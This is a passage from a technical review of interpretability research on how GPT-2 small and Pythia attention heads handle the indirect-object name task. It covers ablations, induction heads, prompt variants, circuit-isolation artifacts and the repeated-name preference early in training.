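The formula assumes that copying is proportional to attention and equally strong from every mention. The first assumption has some support. Over 500 samples, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between a name mover's attention to a name and how strongly the head's output pointed towards that name's logit. For "John", they summed the attention to S1 and S2.

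Now suppose the head attends equally to all three mentions. "John" receives two thirds of its attention to names and "Mary" one third. If that attention totals 0.59, the amount that the name movers normally give "Mary", "John" gets about 0.39 and "Mary" about 0.20. The head's contribution is then $-0.20c$, compared with $+0.59c$ if all of that attention went to "Mary", so it favours "John" about a third as strongly as it would have favoured "Mary".

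A preference for "John" after an ablation therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence of a mechanism that seeks out repeated words.

#### Why real heads need not attend equally

An attention head has no rule that gives every name the same weight. If $s_i$ is the score for the match between the query and the key at position $i$, the attention to that position is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

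A head attends equally to the two mentions of "John" only if their attention scores are equal. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the keys come from different positions in the sentence, and by the middle layers the residual stream at S2 also contains the output of the duplicate token and induction heads.

Suppose that "Mary" and the first "John" have the same score but the second "John" scores lower by $\delta$. The share of attention to names that goes to "John" is then

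$$\frac{1 + e^{-\delta}}{2 + e^{-\delta}}.$$

This is two thirds when $\delta = 0$, 58% when $\delta = 1$ and 51% when $\delta = 3$. A modest difference in scores therefore removes most of the advantage of being mentioned twice.

After the most severe edit to the S-inhibition heads, head 9.9 had an inhibition score of 0.04, so the formula for its contribution gives $c\,(0.04 - a_{\text{S2}})$. Head 9.9 would therefore favour "John" if it gave the second mention more than 0.04 of its attention, and "Mary" if it gave less.

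Heads can also attend more to a particular position in the prompt. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) studies Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger language model, on prompts in which the current token has had several different successors. Some induction heads attend more to the first of these successors, and others to the last. These heads are not name movers in GPT-2 small, but the result makes equal attention to all candidates a poor default assumption for heads that copy.

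A head that attends more to one position in the prompt can appear to favor repeated names. The next table uses the formula with $c = 1$ for a head that attends only to names.

| Where the head attends | IO first (Mary, John, John) | S first (John, Mary, John) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mentions equally | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| First mention only | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second mention only | −1 | +1 | 0 |
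| Last mention only | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A balanced test set cancels a preference for the first or second mention, but a head that prefers the most recent name always copies "John", because S2 comes last in both orders. Such a head would meet the requirement that the model prefer S in both orders, even though it does not detect that the name is repeated.

The 0.24 that remains in the circuit without the S-inhibition heads is evidence against both equal attention and a strong preference for the most recent name. But different heads could still have opposite tendencies that this figure doesn't show, since several of the backup heads attend unevenly to the names.

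Copying that depends on which name a head reads also occurs in other models. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that certain heads in early training checkpoints of Pythia follow whichever name is at S1. For GPT-2 small, the evidence for name copying is the name movers' general ability to copy and the shift in their attention.

### Heads that pass both tests

Name copying is hard to distinguish from induction because the heads that do the two jobs overlap. Wang and colleagues found that, on the repeated random sequences, most of the name movers and backup name movers also raised the logit of the correct next token, while the negative name movers lowered it. These sequences have no giver or receiver, so the heads evidently do more than copy names in sentences like the Mary-and-John prompt.

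Variengien notes that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both standard measures of induction, as are heads 5.5 and 6.9. By this test, two of the three name movers are induction heads. The measures are how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and how much it raises the logit of that following token.

Whether that settles the question depends on how we define an induction head. Variengien separates a mechanistic definition from a behavioural one. The mechanistic definition comes from two-layer models without MLPs and refers to one mechanism, in which a previous token head feeds an induction head. The behavioural definition requires only that a head score highly on repeated random tokens, by whatever mechanism.

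A high induction score on random tokens is weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. Random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so induction is one of the few useful rules left. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things on natural text and use induction only when nothing else works. Head 9.9 may be one of them. On random tokens it copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, while on the name task it copies a name that the S-inhibition signal helps it select.

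So it is fair to say that heads capable of induction copy "Mary", and that they probably copy "John" when the signal is gone. It doesn't follow that they copy "John" *by* induction, since "John" doesn't follow an earlier "to". Whether the copying is induction depends on how the heads choose where to attend, not just on which heads are involved or what they output.

### The thirty-head induction group

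A test of the induction account has to disable induction, and removing a few well-known heads doesn't do that. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a much larger group of heads that matters for it in GPT-2 small. (This is not the Wang who led the work on the name-completion circuit.)

The method starts from the weights alone. For each pair of components, it measures how far the directions that the earlier one writes overlap with the directions that the later one reads. If $W$ is the matrix with which a component writes and $R$ the matrix with which another reads, their coupling is

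$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 is the maximum. Wang kept the 1,051 unusually strong connections out of 28,512 possible ones between heads, then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into groups with many connections inside each group.

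One group of 30 heads contained the five heads with the highest induction scores in this study (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10), previous token head 4.11, and name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The algorithm grouped these two name movers with the five induction heads in all ten runs with different random seeds, but never grouped name mover 10.0 with them.

Wang then tested the group on blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The "induction gain" is the model's average prediction loss on the first block minus its average loss on the copy. In the intact model, the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21, a gain of 12.40. The table shows the share of this gain that disappeared when Wang mean-ablated each set of heads.

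| Heads removed | Number of heads | Induction gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Five top induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other members of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 members | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers (median) | 30 | 1.9% |

The five top heads account for less than two thirds of the gain by themselves. Removing the other 25 members together reduces the gain by 72.9%, although removing only head 4.11 reduces it by 1.9% and removing only the remaining 24 reduces it by 13.5%. Many of these heads can evidently compensate for one another's removal. If copying survived the removal of the five top heads, that would therefore be only weak evidence against induction, because much of the induction mechanism would remain.

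The group's membership is less certain than its total effect. Removing the 24 remaining members reduces the copying of random tokens by 13.5%, but removing one of the five matched random sets reduced it by 36.1%. The whole group stands out much more clearly, since removing a random set of 30 never reduced copying by more than 4.9%. The removal also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so it doesn't only affect the copying of random tokens.

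The loss of induction doesn't show that all 30 heads perform induction themselves. Head 4.11, for example, stores information about previous tokens that other heads use. Wang also didn't measure the effect on name completion. The result matters here because it identifies what an experimenter would have to remove.

### A joint ablation that could separate the accounts

The experiment should begin by removing the four S-inhibition heads from the full model. Removing the induction group first would also weaken the signal that keeps the name movers away from "John". An increase in "John" could then come from the loss of inhibition, which could also make a decrease hard to see. Once the S-inhibition heads are gone, removing the induction group can no longer affect "John" through them.

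The next step is to remove the induction group but leave name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in place. Those two heads have a role in both accounts, so removing them with the group would reduce the copying of "John" on either account. They should be removed separately, together with 10.0 and the backups. Any S-inhibition heads in the group would already have been removed.

The logit difference is not enough to read the result. If the name movers copy both names about equally, removing them would lower both logits and leave the difference near zero. A better measure compares "John" with a name that doesn't appear in the prompt, such as "Paul":

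$$m_{\text{S}} = z_{\text{S}} - z_{\text{absent}}.$$

Averaged over many names, this measure should be near zero if the model favors the repeated name no more than an absent one. The same measure for "Mary" would show whether a removal affects one name or both. The two accounts then make different predictions.

| Removed as well as the S-inhibition heads | If induction heads supply "John" | If name movers supply "John" |
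|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $m_{\text{S}}$ well above zero | $m_{\text{S}}$ well above zero |
| Induction group without 9.6 and 9.9 | Large fall | Little change |
| Name movers and backups | Little change | Large fall |
| Both sets | Large fall | Large fall |

If each removal alone caused a moderate fall in $m_{\text{S}}$, the two sets would probably be working together, for example with the name movers using the induction heads' output. If $m_{\text{S}}$ stayed high after both removals, that would point to heads in neither set. Such heads may exist. In a comment on the essay about induction heads, Variengien reports finding heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the tests for induction.

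The experiment has to use the full model, because the isolated circuit is unreliable for this kind of combined removal. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal makes the circuit and the full model behave differently. Each of the four sets they list contains at least one induction head and one previous token head. One set combines two name movers (9.6 and 9.9) with two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2).

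A few controls would make the result easier to trust. The averages that replace the heads' outputs should come from three-name prompts. A run on repeated random tokens would check that induction has stopped, and removing random heads from the same layers would show how much of the change comes from general damage. Repeating the removal of the induction heads at END alone would let the model process the rest of the sentence normally.

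The remaining possibility is that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 themselves choose "John" by induction. If so, they must use information at the first "John" about the token before it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the previous token heads' output at the first "John" and checking whether the name movers still attend to "John". If they are copying names without induction, their attention should change little.

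### Copying without useful inhibition in the coloured-objects task

In a different task, copying heads receive no useful inhibition even with every head intact. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied this task in GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small performs poorly on it.

The prompt begins with a solved example, then describes three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium answered correctly on 49.6% of 1,000 prompts, and its answer was always one of the three colours in the new question. The model evidently identified the candidate colours but often selected the wrong one.

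The last step of the colour task's circuit uses largely the same heads as name completion. Mover heads, GPT-2 medium's counterpart of the name movers, attend to the colours and copy them to the output. By one count, the two tasks share 25 of the 32 most important heads. The main difference is that in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads collect information about which object the question refers to and direct the mover heads towards the right colour.

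When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from a random choice among three candidates. The mover heads kept copying candidates but had no reliable way to choose between them. However, blocking shifted attention away from the correct colour when it came first or last in the list, but not when it came second. This agrees with the point that copying heads can prefer certain positions.

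#### Switching the inhibition on

The inhibition heads from the name task are active here but contribute nothing useful. Merullo and colleagues found that these heads attend to all three candidate colours and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the preference for the correct colour by 1–3%. The negative mover head, 19.1, mostly attends to the first token and has little effect.

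Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Inhibition heads and negative mover head | 93.7% |

The combined edit corrected most of the errors and caused no new ones. Both kinds of head were necessary to reach 93.7%. Head 19.1 lowers the logits of the wrong colours directly, so part of the improvement does not depend on the mover heads. The inhibition heads also changed what the mover heads did. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%.

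These accuracies show that later parts of the model respond to a correct inhibition signal, even on a task where they don't normally receive one. The accuracies don't measure an ability the model had on its own, because the experimenters used the right answer to choose where the inhibition heads should attend.

#### What the task can show about repeated names

The experiment supports an important part of the account of name copying without inhibition. Mover heads copy plausible candidates even without an inhibition signal, and a good signal improves their selection. If GPT-2 small works the same way, its name movers should keep copying names after the S-inhibition heads are removed.

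It provides much less evidence about *which* name they would copy. Each of the three candidate colours occurs once in the question, so no wrong answer is comparable to "John", which appears twice while the right answer appears once. A wrong colour may also occur in the solved example, but the task doesn't link that repetition to being wrong, and Merullo and colleagues don't report whether such colours were chosen more often. An accuracy of 49.6% is evidence of poor selection among the candidates, not of a preference for repeated ones.

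The question repeats the object, so "pencil" occurs once in the list and again when the question asks for its colour. Heads that detect duplicates and induction heads respond to this repetition. Many of them are the same heads as in name completion, but here their signal helps the model find the right colour, whereas in name completion it helps the model avoid the wrong name. Whether the model copies or avoids a repeated word therefore depends on the later heads that use the signal.

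The colour task also gives a clear prediction for strict induction, which the name task doesn't. The prompt ends with "A:", and the solved example contains an earlier "A:" followed by its answer, say "Orange", which strict induction would copy. GPT-2 medium never gave that answer unless the colour was also one of the three new candidates. Its inhibition heads normally attend to the old answer, which might prevent the model from repeating it. However, the forced edit moved their attention away from the old answer and caused no new errors, so on prompts the model had answered correctly, the edit did not make it fall back on strict induction.

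## Prompts on which the unmodified model chooses the repeated name

Changing the prompt can test whether GPT-2 small defaults to the repeated name, without removing any heads. The model normally uses the repetition of "John" to tell the two names apart. If the prompt also repeats "Mary", repetition no longer distinguishes them, so a model that defaults to "John" should choose it. In the published tests, the intact model chooses "John" more often on such prompts, but it still favors "Mary" on average and on most prompts.

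A default of copying names in proportion to their number of mentions would produce a tie here, since each name now occurs twice. But a default of copying the most recent name would still produce "John", because S2 remains the last name in the prompt.

### An extra mention of either name

Wang and colleagues added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to their prompts, between the opening that names both people and the part in which John gives something. They used five such sentences, all unrelated to the rest of the prompt. In a control set they put "John" in the added sentence instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

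| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | S above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Adding a third "John" slightly increases the preference for "Mary", even though a head that spread its attention evenly over the names would now give "John" three quarters of it. This counts against any default toward "John" strong enough to overcome the S-inhibition signal. It doesn't rule out a weaker default, because the signal is intact on these prompts and its token part makes the name movers avoid every mention of "John".

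The second "Mary" has a much larger effect. The odds of "Mary" over "John" fall from about 35 to 1 to 3.4 to 1, though "Mary" remains more likely. The probability of "John" also seems to rise, from between 1% and 2% to roughly 10%. These estimates come from dividing the mean probability of IO by the odds, which is only approximate for averages.

Ordinary variation accounts for most of the 23.4%, so the figure need not reflect a group of prompts on which the model strongly favours "John". If the logit differences are normally distributed and keep their original standard deviation of about 1.45, moving the mean to 1.23 would by itself put S ahead on about 20% of prompts.

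The shift might occur because the model lost its cue against "John" or because it gained a cue against "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". If the heads read a mark of repetition there, they would reduce the name movers' attention to "Mary" too. "John" would then gain for the same reason as in the patching experiments with an inverted signal, and no default would be needed to explain the shift. Wang and colleagues left the mechanism open, since neither their standard prompts nor their three-name prompts contain a second "Mary".

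### Two and three mentions of the right name

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on prompts of this kind. The "DoubleIO" prompts add "Mary was happy" between the opening clause and the sentence in which John gives something. The "TripleIO" prompts also add a second statement about her, "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each type.

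| Prompts | Mentions of IO and S | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 2 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2 and 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| TripleIO | 3 and 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model ranked "John" above "Mary" on about 11% of the DoubleIO prompts, half the rate that Wang and colleagues found with much the same design. The rate evidently depends on the choice of sentences and templates.

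The TripleIO prompts are the more useful test of copying by frequency, because "Mary" is now the name with the most mentions. If the model favoured names in proportion to their mentions, it should prefer "Mary" more strongly. Instead the logit difference falls again, so each extra "Mary" weakens the full model's preference for "Mary", just as the third "John" did not make "John" more likely. In the intact model, then, the inhibition that follows a repetition outweighs whatever a name gains from another mention, though a tendency to copy may still be present.

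### S2 hacking

The isolated circuit ranks "Mary" first with near-perfect accuracy on both kinds of prompt, without the same decline. Yet the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for it, which removes every duplicated name and outputs the one that is left, would leave no name at all. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate a circuit, and called the effect "S2 hacking".

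1. In the full model, the second "Mary" and the second "John" both compete for the S-inhibition heads' attention. Head 8.6, for example, divides its attention between them.
2. The published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other repeated name occurs in the standard prompts.
3. The mean ablation that isolates the circuit therefore removes the work of those heads at the second "Mary" and keeps their work at the second "John".
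4. Head 8.6 now attends mainly to the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads suppress attention to "John" alone.
5. The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy her name.

The ablation gives the circuit information the full model doesn't have about which of the two repetitions to act on. Nainani and colleagues found that the effect runs mainly through S-inhibition head 8.6, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and duplicate token head 3.0.

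S2 hacking doesn't occur on standard prompts, which repeat only one name, so it can't explain the logit difference of 0.24 that remains after the S-inhibition heads are removed. But it is an example of a weakness in the full model that doesn't appear when the circuit is tested in isolation, and a circuit-only test of a default on DoubleIO prompts would be nearly useless.

The full model's logit difference is 2.26 lower on TripleIO prompts than on standard ones, while the circuit's is 0.06 higher. Both receive the same words, including the extra mentions of "Mary", but the main thing the circuit lacks is the processing that marks those mentions as repeats. This suggests that most of the full model's decline comes from a new signal against "Mary", not from a loss of the signal against "John". The comparison is confounded, however, because isolating the circuit also disables every head outside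 the 26.

### An extra "Mary" in the name of a park

An extra mention of a name has far less effect when it is incidental. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 128 pairs of prompts that differ in only one word, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" and the same prompt with "Cedar Park". The prompts are built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names.

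With "Mary Park", the logit difference was 0.23 lower on average. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.84, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.38, so the effect is probably real but small. The share of prompts on which "Mary" had a higher logit than "John" fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a change of about one prompt in 128.

The duplicate token heads detected the repetition. They placed 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary" from the park's name, compared with almost none from "Cedar". Yet the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John". One didn't shift its attention at all, and two others shifted a fair amount to the park's name but still attended more to "John". The name movers still attended mostly to "Mary".

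Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to make the model avoid it. Something else must help the S-inhibition heads select the second "John", perhaps its position or its role as the subject of the last clause. The post reports only attention and no patching, so the cause is unknown.

The duplication cue was present for both names in these prompts, but the model could still identify which one to avoid. Its continued preference for "Mary" shows that the override is robust, but the prompts don't test what the model would do by default, without the override.

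The effect of Wang and colleagues' added sentence was ten times as large, at 2.32. The same sentences about "John" left the preference intact, so the extra length isn't the reason. Grammar is a more likely explanation. Mary is the subject of a clause in "Mary had a good day", as John is at S2, but in "Mary Park" the name doesn't refer to a person. If the S-inhibition heads respond to repeated subjects, the added sentence should interfere with them and the park's name shouldn't. A direct test would compare "Mary saw a friend" with "A friend saw Mary" in the same place.

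### Failures on ordinary prompts

The intact model also chooses "John" on some prompts in which only "John" occurs twice. These failures may be better evidence, because the prompt contains no reason to reject "Mary".

*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* covers every combination of the original names, places, objects and templates with S first, about 9 million prompts. GPT-2 small gave S the higher logit on 1.348% of them, or about 125,000. GPT-2 medium did so on 0.044% and GPT-2 large on 0.064%.

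The model really does choose S over IO on these prompts, but the choice depends heavily on the names. When Lisa is the subject, the mean logit difference across the possible indirect objects is only about 1.8, half the usual value. The difference drops to 0.28 or less when the indirect object is Katie, Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. A general rule in favour of repeated names should not depend on whether the name is Lisa. A bias towards the token "Lisa", or difficulty in telling certain names apart, would explain the pattern better.

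Name order may also matter. Wang and colleagues' prompts include both orders and have a failure rate of 0.7%, about half of 1.348%. If the two sets are otherwise alike, nearly all the failures must come from prompts with S first, where "John" is both the repeated name and the first name. That would look more like a tendency to choose the first name than a tendency to choose the repeated one. Running the same 9 million combinations with IO first would test this.

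#### The audit with a score of 79.7%

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, reports a much higher failure rate. GPT-2 small failed on 61 of 300 prompts, an accuracy of 79.7%, which could mean that it often answers "John".

Most of the gap from the usual 99.3% comes from the audit's stricter definition of success. The usual figure compares only the indirect object's name (IO) with the repeated name (S), whereas the audit took the model's most likely continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the indirect object's name. An answer beginning with "the" or "his" therefore fails, even if "Mary" is much more likely than "John".

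The failures are also concentrated in prompts where the object was "the keys". Of these 45 prompts, 42 failed, compared with 19 of the other 255. Without them, accuracy is 92.5%, close to the 91% found in an earlier evaluation when it also counted third words as errors. In repeat runs with other random samples of prompts, the failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their objects come from Wang and colleagues' lists, but "keys" may not be on those lists. The object list in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) consists of "ring", "kiss", "bone", "basketball", "computer", "necklace", "drink" and "snack". The standard templates also put "a" before the object at its first mention, which wouldn't fit "keys". The prompts behind the 99.3% may therefore not include "keys", the audit's largest source of failures.

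Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report how many of the 61 failures were choices of "John", but they released the model's outputs, so anyone could count them. If S beat IO as rarely as on standard prompts, it would do so on about 2 of the 300 prompts, or about 4 at the rate from the 9 million combinations. Most of the failures are therefore probably other words. This is especially plausible for the keys prompts, because "gave the keys to" often precedes "the" or "his" in ordinary English.

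The search for an internal cause doesn't point to repeated names either. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, on the residual stream entering layer 8. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Deleting it from the keys prompts didn't improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four repeat runs, other features ranked first. Without the keys prompts, only 5 of the 24,576 features still had a statistically significant association with failure, down from 146.

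### Whether a changed prompt tests the same mechanism

One could object that the model may use different heads when a sentence is added to the prompt. The results would then describe the model's behaviour but provide little evidence about the circuit that researchers ablate.

The model seems to use the same heads on these prompts. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on their own prompts and recovered every head in the original circuit. The connections between heads overlapped with the original ones by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the differences were additional connections from the extra words.

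But the same heads can exchange different information on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier outputs cause a head to attend where it does. The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, these depended strongly on the order of the names, and the signals the heads received differed systematically between clusters. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also found subtle differences between the two name orders, though its account otherwise agreed with the published circuit. If swapping two names changes the signals, adding a sentence about Mary probably does too.

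The objection is therefore partly right. Even if the same heads are involved, the model's preference for "John" on a DoubleIO prompt could have a different cause from its preference for "John" after an ablation, so neither result can substitute for the other.

Prompts alone can't separate any default toward repeated names from the inhibition, because in the intact model the repetition that such a default would act on also triggers the inhibition. A prompt that repeats "John" can weaken the inhibition or direct some of it at "Mary", but can't remove it. Separating the two requires either an ablation or a model that hasn't yet learned to inhibit, such as one from early in training.

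## The preference for the repeated name during training

Early in training, some language models prefer the repeated name, "John", even with all their heads intact. In the Pythia models this preference lasts for a few thousand training steps, and Dahiya and Blondin traced much of it to attention heads that copy the repeated name. This is the clearest published case of repeated-name copying. If the same copying continued in finished models, masked by inhibition, it would also be evidence that they favor the repeated name by default, but most measurements on finished Pythia models count against that.

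### The below-chance window

Pythia's developers trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model. Each training step updates the weights on a batch of about 2.1 million tokens, and full training takes 143,000 steps. From step 1,000 on, the developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

Dahiya and Blondin ran name-completion prompts on these checkpoints, with both name orders and with each name in both roles. They measured accuracy as how often the model gave IO a higher logit than S. This should be about 50% in a model that can't tell the roles apart. In the three models they studied most closely, accuracy started near 50%, fell well below it and then rose to nearly 100%. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor.

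| Model | Floor | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference at the floor | Logit difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Step 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Pythia 410M | Step 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | 3.093 |
| Pythia 1B | Step 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | 3.226 |

At the floor, Pythia 160M favours the repeated name at odds of about 2.1 to 1. This reversal occurs without any ablation. Because the set is balanced, a bias towards common names or the first name can't explain it.

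The model gets better at predicting text in general both before and after it reaches its floor on names. On a fixed sample of text from Pythia's training corpus, the 160M model's average prediction loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.68 at step 10,000. Pythia 410M also does well at grammar around the time it reaches its floor. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested ten training runs of Pythia 410M on subject–verb agreement, where the model must match "is" or "are" to the subject. Median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000, when the official 410M model reaches its floor on names.

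The dip also appears in other training runs. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine other 160M runs that differ in their random seed, the order of their training data or their initial weights. All nine fell below 50%, and their lowest scores ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, averaging 27.7%. With new names and templates, the official 160M model's lowest score was 34.2%. Of 34 sentences that the researchers wrote by hand with more varied syntax, it preferred the right name in only one.

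An earlier workshop paper, *Detection Without Suppression*, reports the dip in 15 runs from two model families. It gives Pythia 160M's accuracy during the dip as 41% instead of 31.7%, so the exact depth may depend on the prompts or the checkpoint.

### What the model would write at the floor

Pythia 160M would rarely answer "John", even when it gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". At the floor, the mean probability is 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the correct one. Dahiya and Blondin found that the model's most likely next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

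The repeated name is still a fairly strong candidate, with a median rank of 7 among all tokens, compared with 13 for the correct name. In the 1B model the ranks are 57 and 98, so both names are unlikely answers. The early models prefer the repeated name to the correct one, but they haven't yet learned that a name belongs after "to" in these sentences.

Scoring only the next token could also distort the comparison, so the researchers built prompts in which each full name takes two tokens and added the log probabilities of the two tokens. Pythia 160M preferred the correct full name on 7.5% of these prompts at the floor and on 93.3% after training.

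### Where in the prompt the preference arises

To find out which part of the prompt favours "John", Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M. The replacement came from a prompt with a third name in that position, such as "Mary and John … Alice gave a drink to". At the floor, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. A random vector of the same size raised it to +0.167, so the change comes from removing the original state at the second "John", not from inserting another name.

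In the finished model, the same two replacements lowered the logit difference from 3.790 to −0.333 and −0.336. The state at the second "John" therefore pushes the model towards "John" early in training and towards "Mary" later.

The first "John" matters too. Replacing its state with a random vector at the floor raised the logit difference by 2.15, more than twice the effect at the second "John" (S2). If early Pythia simply preferred the most recent name, the second "John" should have mattered more.

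*Detection Without Suppression* reports that the patch had an effect of exactly 0.000 at a position other than S2. If that position came before S2, the effect had to be zero, because the two prompts are identical up to S2 and the patch would have replaced each state with itself. The random replacements in the later preprint are a better control. They have large effects at every position the researchers tested, but only the effect at S2 changes sign during training.

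The state at S2 contains both the name and the information that it has occurred before. In the workshop paper, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, detected the repetition from this state with 99% accuracy during the dip. Accuracy was about 89% in a model with random weights, so most of it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

In the preprint, the researchers then subtracted the direction that best separates repeated from non-repeated names. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions made almost no difference. Removing the cause of the preference for "John" should have made "Mary" more likely, so this repetition signal does not explain the preference at the floor.

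### The heads that copy "John"

The better explanation is that some heads copy the name itself. Dahiya and Blondin tested this in the three official models and in a 160M model that they trained themselves, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Its floor is at step 2,850. They first had to select the heads without using the prompts on which they would later measure the effect:

1. They replaced each head's output in turn at the floor. They kept a head if its replacement raised both the probability of the correct name and that name's lead over the repeated name and an unrelated third name.
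2. They ranked the remaining heads on new prompts and then froze the set, so that no later result could influence the choice.
3. They divided the remaining names and templates into two groups with nothing in common. On the first group they used prompts without a repeated name and averaged each frozen head's output at END.
4. On the second group they used ordinary prompts with a repeated name, replaced all the frozen heads' outputs at END with these averages and measured the logit difference.

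This mean ablation uses much the same kind of reference prompts as the standard one in GPT-2 small. In both, the average does not indicate any particular name.

| Model at its floor | Frozen heads | Change in logit difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
| Retrained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | 0.004 to 0.362 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
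| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | 0.165 to 0.640 |

Removing the heads' contribution shifted the preference toward "Mary" in all four models, but the share of the repeated-name preference this could explain varies widely. In the official 160M model, the effect of +0.804 would cancel the whole floor value of −0.753. The effect would cancel about 70% of the floor value in the 1B model and about 40% in the 410M model. These shares are rough because the floor values come from other prompts, but a good part of the preference at 410M must come from something other than these heads.

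The researchers also measured the correct name's lead over either the repeated name or a name absent from the prompt, whichever scored higher. This lead grew in all four models, but the intervals exclude zero only for the official 160M and 410M models. The evidence that the heads raise "John" relative to "Mary" is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing them makes "Mary" a better answer overall.

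#### Changing the name that the heads read

A head could raise the logit of "John" without reading "John" anywhere, for example by raising the logits of common names. So Dahiya and Blondin changed only the name available to the frozen heads at the first "John".

The researchers ran a second prompt with the same S2 but a different name at S1. They took the frozen heads' value vectors at S1 (the information that the heads copy from there) and put them into the original run. The words of the original prompt stayed the same, including the second "John".

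If the heads copy the name they read, substituting another name should lower the logit of the repeated name and raise that of the substituted name. This happened in all four models. In the official 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. In the other three models, the repeated name's logit fell by 0.36 to 0.73 and the substituted name's rose by 0.42 to 0.75.

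This identifies a source for the preference, which none of the GPT-2 small ablations does. It is also evidence against recency as the whole explanation, because the name in question is the first mention of S.

#### Whether other heads would do as well

To check whether any large set of heads that attend to names might have a similar effect, the researchers built 200 control sets for each 160M model. For each selected head, they chose a substitute in the same layer with similar attention to the three name mentions, a similar output size and a similar direct effect on the repeated name's logit.

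In the official 160M model, the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on these prompts, while the control sets changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. In the retrained model, the best control set raised it almost as much as the selected heads did (0.316 versus 0.319). On the stricter measure with a third name, at least one control set did better than the selected heads.

#### No extra boost for a matching name

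The model might also detect that the names at S1 and S2 match and then raise the logit of the matching name. That would be a real repetition rule, beyond copying each mention separately. To test for it, Dahiya and Blondin measured a name's logit in four versions of the prompt. Let $z_{ab}$ be the logit of "John", where $a$ is 1 if "John" is at S1 and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the same for S2. The interaction is

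$$I = z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}.$$

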